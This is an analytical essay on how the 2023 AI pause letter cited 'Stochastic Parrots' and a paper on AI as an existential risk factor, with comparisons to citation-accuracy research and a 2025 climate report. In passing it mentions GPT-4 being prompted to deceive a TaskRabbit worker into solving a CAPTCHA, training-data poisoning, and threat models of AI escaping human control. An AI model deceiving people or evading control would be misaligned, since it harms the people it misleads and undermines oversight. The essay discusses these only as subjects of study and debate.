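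Gebru's reason also goes somewhat beyond the text. The paper warns that hype can mislead the public and researchers, and it calls for care in describing what models can do, but it is hard to find a passage that ranks overclaiming among the biggest harms. The abstract mentions neither hype nor intelligence. Most of the harms the paper describes come from readers who mistake a machine's text for a person's, which they can do without being told that the machine is clever. The fake supporters on an extremist forum, for example, would be most effective if nobody mentioned a machine.

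She had still noticed an important difference between the letter and the paper. "Stochastic Parrots" warns about machines that appear to understand but do not, whereas the letter's drafters were worried about machines that can do what people do. A few lines below the opening sentence, the drafters wrote that existing systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks, which is the sort of statement "Stochastic Parrots" had told readers to distrust. "The opposite" is a reasonable description of how the two documents explain the danger, but it is too strong for the sentence with the footnote. It would have been more accurate to complain that the paper has little to do with that sentence's main claim.

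The paper's recommendations were closer to the letter's than this dispute suggests. Bender and her colleagues had asked whether ever larger language models were "inevitable or necessary", and wanted the field to back away from them. The proposed pause would have gone a small way towards that, though for other reasons and without the documentation rules they wanted. Bender and her colleagues would have had much less to complain about if the letter's drafters had cited the paper next to the proposed pause, as an earlier argument against racing to build bigger models.

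### The parrot in 2026

Since 2023, people have argued much more about the phrase "stochastic parrot" than about the letter's footnote. Salvaggio (2026) called the phrase "an increasingly contested analogy" in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the passage that introduced it, and noted that Bender and Mitchell had both published updates that year. Bender's is titled "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", and Mitchell's came out in March.

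In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) defended the phrase for large language models, despite the essay's title. She withheld it only from "AI systems", which she treats as a separate category. In her account, training rewards a model for correctly predicting the next piece of text. The model normally puts together short stretches that are likely to follow what came before, rather than reproducing whole documents. She wrote that the phrase was meant to name an error in reasoning, in which people conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

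Bender has not softened her position either. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that the phrase was a way "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) objected even to saying that AI makes mistakes or answers questions, because such words hide how different these systems are from human thinking. The same month, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argued that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers software that predicts the shapes of proteins, chess programs and text generators, and she thinks that grouping them together helps companies to sell them. If she is right, the letter's opening sentence, which begins with "AI systems", makes a claim about technologies that don't form a coherent group.

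According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, AI models now reason at the level of human experts or even geniuses in many abstract fields, including research mathematics. AI agents also regularly finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. In 2023 people could reasonably disagree about whether human-competitive intelligence existed. If the phrase means matching people at difficult intellectual work, AI now plainly has it in several fields.

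Mitchell is right that fluency doesn't prove intelligence, but the case for intelligence no longer depends on fluency, which is a problem for the "stochastic parrot" argument. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that the coherence of a model's text was "in the eye of the beholder", because human readers supply the meaning. But software can now test some of what models produce without supplying any meaning, by running their code or checking a mathematical proof step by step.

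A defender of the paper could reply that today's systems differ from those it described. The paper defined a language model as a system that learns to predict text, and companies now give their models further training, for example by rewarding them for solving problems. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it also means the definition did not fully describe GPT-4, the model that prompted the letter, because OpenAI had already given it further training based on people's ratings of its answers.

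None of this affects whether the institute cited the paper well. The letter's opening sentence is easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023, because the systems it describes are no longer hypothetical. But the 2021 paper supported a claim about language models harming society. Its authors made no argument about human-competitive machines, and later progress doesn't change that. Gebru could also be wrong about how capable language models would become and still be right that the drafters should not have used her paper this way.

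How well the paper has held up depends on which of its claims is meant. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates at least seven claims that people make with the phrase. These include the claims that models merely chain words together according to how often they follow each other, that models lack the inner workings needed for reasoning, that their skills collapse in unfamiliar situations, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. The essay treats the first as refuted and the claim about unfamiliar situations as badly weakened. It objects that critics who lose the argument on one claim can move to another without admitting it.

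The essay is less fair when it says that the paper's definition describes simple word-chaining programs. Bender and colleagues explained that newer models take in much longer stretches of text than those older programs, which predicted each word from the previous few. A commenter made a similar point below the essay.

The claim about responsibility has held up best, and even the essay counts it among the "legitimate concerns". Bender and colleagues worried about synthetic text entering conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". Making a model more capable doesn't fix this problem, and may make it worse if people come to rely on the model more.

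Gebru, at least, is also still concerned about environmental harm. Duran (2026) introduced a November 2026 interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, in which she discussed the damage done by AI data centres, most of them far larger than anything considered in the 2021 paper, and said they weren't really necessary.

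## Shiri Dori-Hacohen's paper and her complaint

"Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss human extinction, but the other paper whose author objected to the footnote is mainly about existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI already in use could make an existential catastrophe more likely without ever becoming as intelligent as people. The letter's drafters had therefore cited researchers who took their largest worry seriously. Dori-Hacohen's main objection was that the letter tied this risk to AI as intelligent as people rather than to current and near-term systems.

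### A paper between two fields

Benjamin Bucknall, then at Uppsala University in Sweden, worked on the paper as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Dori-Hacohen runs a laboratory that studies threats to the online information ecosystem, according to the University of Connecticut. The group AI Safety Support introduced them. Their paper appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in August 2022.

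Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought that researchers who studied the present harms of AI rarely asked whether those harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and that those who studied existential risk from AI often began by assuming machines at least as capable as humans. They accepted that some of the risks from such machines were "valid" and deserved attention, but they wanted researchers to consider weaker systems too, and hoped to "bridge the gap between the two fields".

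Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took the idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord counts extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war might push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen asked whether AI could be a risk factor, considering only systems that already existed or that developers had "a clear path" to building and deploying.

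### Power and information

AI can change who has power over whom. Governments that fear falling behind may start an arms race in AI, and then cooperate less, take fewer precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. Many people in the West worry that China would use AI more harmfully than the United States would. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed out that this belief could be dangerous whether or not it is true, because the fear alone can intensify the race.

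Governments also struggle to regulate the largest technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen added that the yearly revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would rank 54th among countries by GDP. That comparison overstates Alphabet's size because revenue, unlike GDP, includes payments to suppliers.

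Governments, by contrast, are gaining power over their own citizens, because AI makes surveillance cheap. This shift begins the shortest route to catastrophe in the paper, since a repressive regime that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even without a war or a virus.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen blamed much of the disinformation, hate speech and extreme polarisation online on the way search engines and social networks make money from advertising and use AI to decide what to show people. They also argued that convincing fake video can spread a false story and let people dismiss a genuine recording as fake. AI may help hackers as well, partly because attackers can tamper with what a system learns. In one study the paper cites, adding 8% faulty data to the training data of a system that recommended drug doses changed the doses of half the patients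 by more than 75%.

### The paths to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then connected these trends to the dangers that existential risk researchers usually study, starting with nuclear war. An AI arms race between two nuclear powers could turn into a military confrontation and make a first strike more likely. The smoke from a nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter", with widespread famine and possibly extinction.

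Pandemics could get worse in several ways. Criminals might use AI to design pathogens, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledged that this was speculative at the time. Rival states might build biological weapons, and the international convention against them had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant. Misinformation could also ruin the public's response to an outbreak.

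Misinformation delays action on climate change too, and training AI adds some emissions. The paper puts the emissions from training a single language model at 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. This looks like a rounded-up version of the estimate Bender and colleagues had cited, which would make it just as atypical.

The last path leads to unaligned AGI. Developers in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the result could be catastrophic if they are still doing so when somebody builds AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen said in a footnote that such a race between companies was arguably already under way. A year later, the letter's drafters made much the same complaint about AI laboratories, so the paper would have been a good source for their proposal to pause.

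### Social media and a failed pandemic response

The path from recommender systems to a pandemic draws on several parts of the paper. Put together, the steps are:

1. A social media company earns its money from advertising, so it trains its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, to keep people on the site.
2. Emotional posts, and angry ones in particular, hold people's attention, so the system shows more of them. It also shows users things that fit the views they already have.
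3. Users move further apart politically. Polarised people spread more misinformation, which polarises them further, and foreign governments exploit the division.
4. The public loses trust in political institutions, and politicians become less willing to compromise.
5. A dangerous virus appears. Quarantine, masks and vaccination need wide cooperation, and many people refuse.
6. The virus spreads much further than it had to. If it is deadly enough, civilisation may never recover.

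Nobody in this scenario builds an especially intelligent machine or wants the outcome. The spread of vaccine conspiracy theories on social media throughout the COVID-19 pandemic was also recent evidence for the fifth step.

The extent of AI's role in this is less clear. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote only that social media and its AI had "arguably" driven the loss of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere. People also distrusted vaccines long before recommender systems existed. The sixth step is the weakest, because COVID-19 came nowhere near ending civilisation, and the paper doesn't estimate how much deadlier a virus would have to be to do so.

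Still, a risk factor can matter a good deal without being the main cause of anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that would destroy civilisation unless people responded well, and a 40% chance that they would respond badly. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4%. If polarisation raises the 40% to 50%, the chance of catastrophe rises by a quarter, to 0.5%, even though the pandemic is no more likely to occur.

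### A hypothesis

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered no such numbers. They called their work a position paper and its central claim a hypothesis. A diagram in the paper has arrows running from present AI to each existential risk. They suggested that AI's effect on relations between states might matter most, because it affected five of the six sources of risk. But they described any such deduction as "speculative at best", and the number of arrows does not show how strong each effect is.

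They also left out most of AI's potential benefits, though they expected AI to be a powerful help against the same dangers. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether present AI raises existential risk overall. For example, AI could speed up the design of a vaccine but also persuade people not to take it.

The authors make a bolder claim in the abstract, where they write that their account "demonstrates" causal pathways from AI to existential risks. The letter's drafters could cite that word in defence of "as shown by extensive research". But a pathway can exist and still rarely lead to catastrophe, and the paper has much better evidence for the early steps than for the late ones.

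### What she objected to

Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI can worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence, and that some non-existential risks are "really, really important" but get less attention. Her criticism of Musk was partly practical, because Twitter was about to charge researchers for data and she said this had already affected her laboratory's work.

In an earlier version of its story, Reuters reported that Dori-Hacohen agreed with some of the letter but disputed how its drafters had cited her work. In the corrected version, Reuters wrote only that she "took issue with her work being mentioned", which sounds as if she wanted nothing to do with the letter. Other outlets made her sound even angrier. PC Gamer, in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, introduced her comments as "similarly harsh words" to Mitchell's, although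 her comments about the citation were quite mild.

Her first point describes the paper accurately, but it does not show that the letter's opening sentence is false. The drafters wrote that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, not that *only* such AI can. They could also have argued that stronger systems can do whatever weaker ones can. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves expected progress over the next decade to make the risk factors they described significantly worse.

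That defence works fairly well for misinformation, because a machine that writes as well as a person can produce a great deal of it. It works badly for surveillance and recommender systems, which do harm mainly because of who uses them and for what, and can do so without rivalling human intelligence. A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected either.

Dori-Hacohen's objection was fair as a complaint about emphasis. Anyone who read only the letter's opening sentence would suppose that the serious danger starts when machines rival people, and she and Bucknall had written their paper to challenge that assumption. If the drafters had deleted "with human-competitive intelligence", the sentence, including its mention of humanity, would have fitted the paper's subject.

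The same deletion would have removed most of Gebru and Bender's objection to the citation. Unlike "Stochastic Parrots", Dori-Hacohen's paper supports a claim of grave risk to humanity, but it gives no reason to limit that claim to human-competitive systems.

In the paper, she and Bucknall had tried to interest people in present harms by connecting them to existential ones. Her second point to Reuters, that some non-existential risks deserve attention even without that connection, does not come from the paper. It is compatible with the paper's position, but it is a criticism of public priorities and has little to do with the footnote.

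### The extinction statement

Two months later Dori-Hacohen signed the Center for AI Safety's much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her name is in a copy that the Wayback Machine saved on 31 May 2023, and the Center still lists her among the AI scientists who signed. Her signature is unlikely to be a hoax, because the Center emails people who sign to verify their identity.

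Dori-Hacohen therefore does not dismiss existential risk from AI. Her paper should have made that clear, but few readers of the news stories will have looked at it.

Her signature does not show that she had adopted the letter's view of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone who expected AI to cause extinction by helping to start a nuclear war could sincerely sign the statement. However, the Center introduced it as a way to voice concern about "advanced AI", and she was evidently willing to sign on those terms.

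Dori-Hacohen probably agreed, then, that AI with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks. Tegmark had said that citing people meant claiming they agreed with one sentence, and he may well have been right about her, at least on the claim about risk. But the drafters had also written that research had *shown* this. Her paper did not study such AI, so it was not evidence of those risks, even if she believed in them.

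Bucknall does not seem to have commented publicly on the letter. Otto Barten, who directs the organisation where Bucknall was an intern, signed the extinction statement, as did José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist thanked in the paper for his comments. Their signatures are little evidence of what Bucknall thought of the footnote.

Dori-Hacohen continued to treat the citation as an honour. Her press profile lists it alongside her prizes, as does her biography on Stanford HAI's *Speakers* page for a workshop on AI safety that November. She could reasonably object to how the drafters used her paper and still be pleased that they cited it.

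### Alignment without human-level AI

Dori-Hacohen was already working on alignment before the letter came out. She and two colleagues had a poster in the programme of the 2022 *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Hendrycks was one of the workshop's organisers. In a later paper, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues proposed measuring misalignment across a whole population of people and machines. They adapted a method she had helped develop for measuring how much people disagree about a topic.

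Their score is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. In the simplest case, *n* agents divide into two groups of sizes *a* and *b* whose goals exclude each other, and the score is

*2ab ÷ n(n − 1)*.

If 100 agents split evenly between two conflicting goals, the score is about 0.51. If they split 90 to 10, it falls to about 0.18. The full model also allows for goals that conflict only partly and for agents who care more about some matters than others. Because two agents can be aligned on one matter and opposed on another, calling an AI system simply "aligned" makes little sense in this model.

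The formula does not depend on how intelligent the agents are. One case study is a system that recommends products to shoppers, and the paper's introduction cites Russell's claim that the AI behind social media is already misaligned with humanity. Dori-Hacohen had expressed the same idea to Reuters. She was applying AI safety concerns to ordinary systems, and did not think they applied only to more advanced systems.

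Dori-Hacohen has become more critical of the field's vocabulary. In 2022 she and Bucknall used the term "AGI" freely. By July 2023 she had publicly denounced the racist, eugenicist and ableist origins of several common AI terms, according to a profile on the website of Diversability, a disability organisation.

She and Mitchell later joined 14 other researchers in arguing that the field should stop making AGI its main goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers disagree about what AGI is, and they declined to define it themselves. They wanted the field to pursue several specific goals instead. This is consistent with having signed the extinction statement, since anyone who thinks AI could end humanity has an extra reason not to make ever more general AI the aim of research.

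One problem they described is an "illusion of consensus", in which sharing a term makes people appear to agree on goals they actually dispute. The letter's drafters ran the same risk by leaving "human-competitive intelligence" undefined.

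## What citing a work commits the writer to

When Reuters asked Max Tegmark about the cited authors' criticism, he said that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". He said it didn't mean that they endorsed the letter, or that the institute agreed with everything they thought.

Tegmark was right that citing researchers does not imply that they endorse the whole letter. Someone who cites a study of lead poisoning in a petition about water pipes is not claiming that its author supports the petition. But Tegmark did claim that the cited researchers agreed with the specific statement their work was cited for. Most writers who add a footnote mean only that the work contains evidence for the statement. His defence could therefore fail even where the source contained good evidence, if its author disagreed with the statement.

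### Did the authors agree with the sentence?

Bender and Gebru clearly did not endorse the sentence. They had denied that language models understand language, and Gebru thought it harmful to call such models human-competitive. They might accept that a machine which really rivaled people could be dangerous, but the drafters also wrote that extensive research had shown this, and people who think no such machine exists are unlikely to agree that research has shown what it can do. By Tegmark's own rule, the institute should not have cited "Stochastic Parrots" for this sentence.

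Dori-Hacohen probably agreed with the letter's claim about risk, since she signed the extinction statement, but there is no sign that she thought research had *shown* it. The citation is therefore acceptable for the claim about risk but doubtful for the claim that research had shown it. Bucknall's opinion is unknown.

Emailing each author would have settled the matter, but that isn't practical for a writer who cites many works. The Weidinger report has 23 authors, who may well disagree with one another. People also change their minds, as Carlsmith did when he raised his estimate of the risk. The more serious problem with Tegmark's rule is that it lets authors veto the conclusions others draw from their work.

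### Evidence without agreement

The usual rule is that a source need only contain evidence for the claim, whatever its authors think. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) gives a good example of why writers need this freedom. The paper examines a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then damages the fibres.

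One laboratory wrote the four most influential papers with data supporting the claim. It also published two papers showing that closely related molecules appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases, which makes them a less likely cause of this one. Greenberg used those two papers as evidence against the claim. The laboratory's researchers might not have liked that, but he had every right to use their data.

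The two disputed papers come somewhat closer to meeting this rule, but neither fully meets it. Both give reasons to think that AI can do grave harm, but neither is specifically a study of human-competitive AI, so each supports the sentence only if some of the AI it discusses qualifies.

### The best case for the drafters

The drafters thought that some of it did. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute described current systems as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". With that premise, the citation of "Stochastic Parrots" becomes part of a reasonable argument:

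1. Large language models can pose profound risks to society.
2. GPT-4 is a large language model, and it has human-competitive intelligence.
3. Therefore, AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society.

Bender and her colleagues supplied evidence for the first step. They were writing about earlier models, but they expected some harms to get worse as models became more fluent, so it was fair to extend their warning to GPT-4. The evidence for the second step came from OpenAI's technical report and Microsoft's paper, which the drafters cited a few lines later. The argument doesn't require Bender to accept the second step.

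This defence is much weaker for Dori-Hacohen's paper, which discusses many systems that no one considers human-competitive, such as the software that chooses posts for social media users.

It also has a weakness in the case of "Stochastic Parrots", which an example may make clearer. Suppose a doctor writes that "addictive drugs can damage the liver, as research has shown", and cites a study that found liver damage in people who took a certain painkiller. The study's author has argued for years that this painkiller is not addictive, and that calling it addictive keeps it from patients who need it. The doctor may be right that the drug is addictive, and the study is good evidence of liver damage, but readers will assume that the researcher considers the drug addictive.

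The drafters gave the same kind of false impression. Their argument needs the second step, but the opening sentence states it only through the adjective "human-competitive", which readers would naturally take as part of the research findings. Whether GPT-4 deserved that description was one of the main disputes in March 2023, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes first in the footnote, thought it did not. The drafters could have cited the paper honestly by adding that these researchers rejected the description.

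The letter's writers could also have dropped the adjective "human-competitive". In its FAQ, the institute told readers who thought AGI was hype that "regardless how we name it" AI was becoming more powerful, and gave three examples of danger. The first was a 2022 demonstration by researchers that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. The second was OpenAI's account of how people could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. The third was a news report about a person who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. None of these examples depends on whether the system had human-competitive intelligence, and the model for designing medicines plainly did not.

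### Citation as persuasion

Scholars have long known that writers cite for reasons other than evidence. In "Referencing as Persuasion", a short theoretical paper from 1977, the sociologist G. Nigel Gilbert argued that scientists use references to convince readers that their results are new, important and correct, so they prefer to cite papers their intended readers already respect. Their choices also signal which group of researchers they belong to. Gilbert offered an interpretation without quantitative data, and later scholars have built on it. *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, which lists him among its sources, treats citations as figures of speech that readers can interpret in several ways. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports research finding that many citations are to works that had little or no influence on the writers citing them.

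Gilbert's account helps explain why the footnote annoyed people. By 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" was probably the best-known paper by critics of large language models. The footnote listed it first, directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so AI ethics and AI safety researchers seemed to support the same sentence. Bender and Gebru had reason to resent being used to suggest an agreement that did not exist. But there is no evidence that the drafters chose the paper for this effect, and they may simply have thought it relevant. Persuasion isn't dishonest in itself, since good evidence also persuades.

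Greenberg tried to measure the damage that persuasive citation can do. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, that discussed the claim about β amyloid. These papers were linked by 675 citations about the claim. He then compared four papers whose data supported the claim with six whose data weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten.

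In three of the six neglected papers, researchers from independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Nobody published a rebuttal to the six papers. Other researchers just didn't mention them, while a few review articles with no new data kept repeating the claim.

Greenberg also named several ways of misusing a source. A "dead end citation" leads to a paper that contains nothing about the claim. "Citation diversion" means citing what a paper contains but changing its meaning. For example, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no trace of the proteins in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the others. In "citation transmutation", a hypothesis becomes a fact merely because people cite it. One group of researchers had suggested that β amyloid deposits in muscle "may represent early changes",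 and a later paper cited them for the flat statement that the deposits appear before other damage.

Transmutation fits the pause letter best. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called their central claim a hypothesis, and Carlsmith's report is an argument with a probability attached to each premise. The letter's opening sentence presented both as part of what extensive research had "shown". Gebru in effect accused the drafters of diversion. That charge is harder to prove because they did not describe her paper, so there is no description to compare with it. Neither disputed paper is a dead end, since both discuss serious risks from AI.

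Greenberg studied one claim, which he chose himself, and did no experiments to test it. His study shows that these distortions happen and can spread widely, but it cannot show how common they are.

### How often citations are wrong

The best source on how often writers misreport the works they cite is Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. They pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of 32,074 "quotations" in medical texts against their sources. (In this field, a quotation is any claim credited to a source, whether or not it copies the source's words.) They estimated that 16.9% were wrong, and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate has not improved since such research began in the 1980s.

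Error rates vary widely around these averages. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The rate also depends on how researchers count. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put it at 25.4%. But many of the studies in that review had counted references, and writers often use one reference for several claims. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the rate for the same studies was 17.0%.

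Their example of a serious error is a claim that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, which was supported by citations to sources that did not mention the syndrome. Their example of a minor error is a report of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The letter's citation of "Stochastic Parrots" falls somewhere between the two. Like the Korsakoff sources, "Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss the subject of the claim, human-competitive intelligence. But it does discuss an earlier version of the technology that the drafters had in mind, so it has some relevance.

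At an error rate of 16.9%, a list of twelve citations would contain about two errors. Two of the twelve works in the footnote drew objections from their own authors, but using that count to compare the letter with an ordinary medical article is too generous to the letter, because authors don't always object to inaccurate citations. None of the twelve works supports the whole sentence as written, so a strict checker would count all twelve citations as errors.

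The percentages probably do not apply to open letters, because most of the pooled studies looked at peer-reviewed research articles. Baethge and Jergas note that researchers have rarely checked editorials or reports published outside journals, the closest things to an open letter. One of the 46 studies, however, covered policy documents on mental health. The letter's drafters had no journal reviewers to catch mistakes, but they also had only a few footnotes to get right.

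The definitions apply fully to an open letter, because anyone can compare a sentence with its source wherever it appears. Errors may also matter more there. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, argued that they are a particular problem for the general public and practising doctors, who do not specialise in the topic and are less likely to notice them. He quoted a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". Few people who read about the pause letter in the news could have judged its sources.

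The drafters footnoted the letter's opening sentence so that readers would not treat it as mere advocacy, which people expect from an open letter and can discount accordingly.

Baethge and Jergas recommend placing each reference directly at the claim it supports and reading the whole source instead of the abstract, which would have helped the letter's writers. They also stress that a writer can make serious errors without bad intent, for instance by misunderstanding a source, and that a badly cited claim may still be true.

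### The American climate report

A much larger dispute of this kind followed in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy released a report that played down the dangers of climate change. Five authors picked by the energy secretary wrote it in two months. The Trump administration used it to support withdrawing the "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which federal limits on emissions depend. At least ten of the scientists whose work the report cited said it misrepresented them, according to NOTUS's *‘A Serious Misuse of My Research’*. Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist, complained in AFP's *US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report* (2025) that the report "completely misrepresents my work".

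Carbon Brief, a news site that covers climate science, asked cited scientists and other experts to check the report. Tandon, Hickman and colleagues collected their answers for the site in *Factcheck* and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the report. The complaints differ in kind, and some are much stronger than others.

Some of the report's citations fail even the looser rule. The report cited a 2024 paper for the claim that plants were continuing to spread and thicken across the globe "with no evidence of slowdown". Delphine Deryng, a climate scientist, pointed out that the paper's abstract says drought had slowed this greening. In another passage, the report used research by James Rae of the University of St Andrews on how acidic the ocean was in the past. Rae called this "a serious misuse". John Kennedy, another climate scientist, explained that Rae's data came from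 corals about 750 metres down and that the report had confused them with figures for the surface, an error that can be confirmed without asking Rae for his opinion.

In other cases the source supported the sentence, but the scientist objected to the impression the sentence gave. The report cited Joy Ward, of Case Western Reserve University, on how badly plants grow with very little carbon dioxide. In the statement that Carbon Brief reprinted, Ward didn't dispute the figures, but said her experiments took place under tightly controlled conditions and left out the droughts, floods and loss of pollinators that plants may face as carbon dioxide rises.

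Critics complained that the report reproduced a diagram from a paper by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather without mentioning the paper's broader points. The climatologist Judith Curry, one of the report's authors, replied on her blog, "sorry Zeke, that's not how it works" (*DOE Climate Assessment Report*, 2025). She is right in principle, because a writer may reuse a diagram without adopting its author's conclusions. Tegmark's rule is the opposite and would let Hausfather forbid the reuse by disagreeing. But Curry's principle applies only when sources support what the writer says, so it cannot excuse the passages about greening and corals. A diagram can also mislead if readers need the missing points to understand it.

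Curry took the rest of Carbon Brief's list more seriously. She found several comments useful and worth considering in a revised report. But she wrote that nearly all of them were labelled "misleading", and that the factual errors were mostly misspelt names and faulty references. Carbon Brief's page does not support this very well, since five of its first eighteen comments are labelled "false". She also skimmed a 439-page rebuttal with contributions from 85 scientists, praised the effort, and said that it had not changed any of her conclusions.

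She did accept some corrections, though. She had cut several sentences from a draft of the section on the sun and written new passages on hurricanes and tornadoes, but she could not publish a revised report because a lawsuit had put the group's work on hold. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The ruling was about secrecy and procedure, and did not address whether the report's citations were accurate.

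The climate report misused its sources more seriously than the pause letter did. In at least one case it cited a paper for a claim that the paper's abstract contradicts, and nobody has found an error that plain in the letter. But the report tied its citations to particular statements, so critics could identify the faulty ones and Curry could say what she would change. The letter cited twelve works together for one sentence, which left Tegmark no particular statement to correct. Readers have good reason to trust vague citations less than specific ones, because vague citations are harder to refute.

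Both disputes suggest a rule between Tegmark's and Curry's. Writers may use evidence without its author's agreement, but they should say they lack that agreement if readers would otherwise assume it.

### The opening sentence rewritten

Under that rule, the drafters could have replaced the opening sentence with three claims, each with its own footnote:

1. *AI systems already in use have led to unfair decisions, and language models reproduce prejudices from their training data.* The footnote would list "Stochastic Parrots", the Weidinger report and Christian's book.
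2. *Two researchers have suggested that such systems could also make catastrophes such as nuclear war more likely.* The footnote would list only Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen.
3. *Others argue that systems able to match or outperform people could permanently escape human control.* The footnote would list Bostrom, Carlsmith, Cohen and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues, Russell and Tegmark.

Two of the twelve works remain. Eloundou and colleagues' estimates would fit better beside the letter's later question about automating jobs. Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly assume that the risk exists, so their guide would be more useful as further reading than as evidence.

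The drafters could still have added that they thought GPT-4 was becoming human-competitive, and cited OpenAI and Microsoft for it. They would not have needed to mention Bender's disagreement, because the first claim would not imply that she shared their view. She and Gebru would still have disliked the letter but would have had no complaint about the footnote. The second claim is close to what Dori-Hacohen told Reuters.

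This version is about twice as long as the original and much less stirring. Only the first claim describes harm that has already happened, and it does little to justify the pause, because stopping work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not make existing ones fairer. The second rests on a single paper. The third matters most for a pause, and it now begins with "others argue", which invites the reader to ask who disagrees. This version also loses two effects of the original: the harms that researchers had documented made the loss of control sound documented too, and the phrase "extensive research" suggested that a whole field agreed.

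The drafters would then have needed a reason to act on a danger that nobody had demonstrated. They could have given Hendrycks's argument from caution as that reason in their second sentence.

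## How the letter was drafted and signed, compared with later statements

Few people had the chance to change the letter's opening sentence before it was published. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that its staff composed the letter after consulting the heads of several AI organisations, whom it does not name, and experts such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. According to the FAQ, everyone else who signed "only found out about the letter when asked to sign".

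The institute has not said who compiled the footnotes. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as the letter's organiser. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, credited Max Tegmark with the letter. Both may be right, but neither says who picked the twelve works.

The letter's second footnote cites a news report from 16 March, so the drafters finished the footnotes at most twelve days before the letter became public on 28 March. Yet Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a study of the early signatories by two MIT students, wrote that the institute had gathered hundreds of signatures "weeks before" publication. Either all of these signatures came in during the last fortnight, or the first signatories saw a version that lacked some of the final text.

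### Whether anyone asked the cited authors

Two of the cited authors, Tegmark and Russell, certainly knew about the letter in advance. Two others, Osborne and Kenton, may have seen it when the institute asked them to sign. No public statement by the institute or the cited authors suggests that anyone was asked about the footnote.

The institute could have emailed Carlsmith or Christian, for example, without leaving a public trace. It is very unlikely to have asked Bender or Gebru, because they would almost certainly have mentioned it when they complained about the letter. Tegmark could also have told Reuters that they had been warned, but he instead explained what he thought a citation meant.

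The institute was already writing to hundreds of researchers about the letter, so contacting every cited author would have been more practical for it than for most writers. It would have needed ten more emails, one for each cited work other than the books by Russell and Tegmark. The drafters might have worried that a critic would leak the text before the embargo ended, but somebody leaked it anyway.

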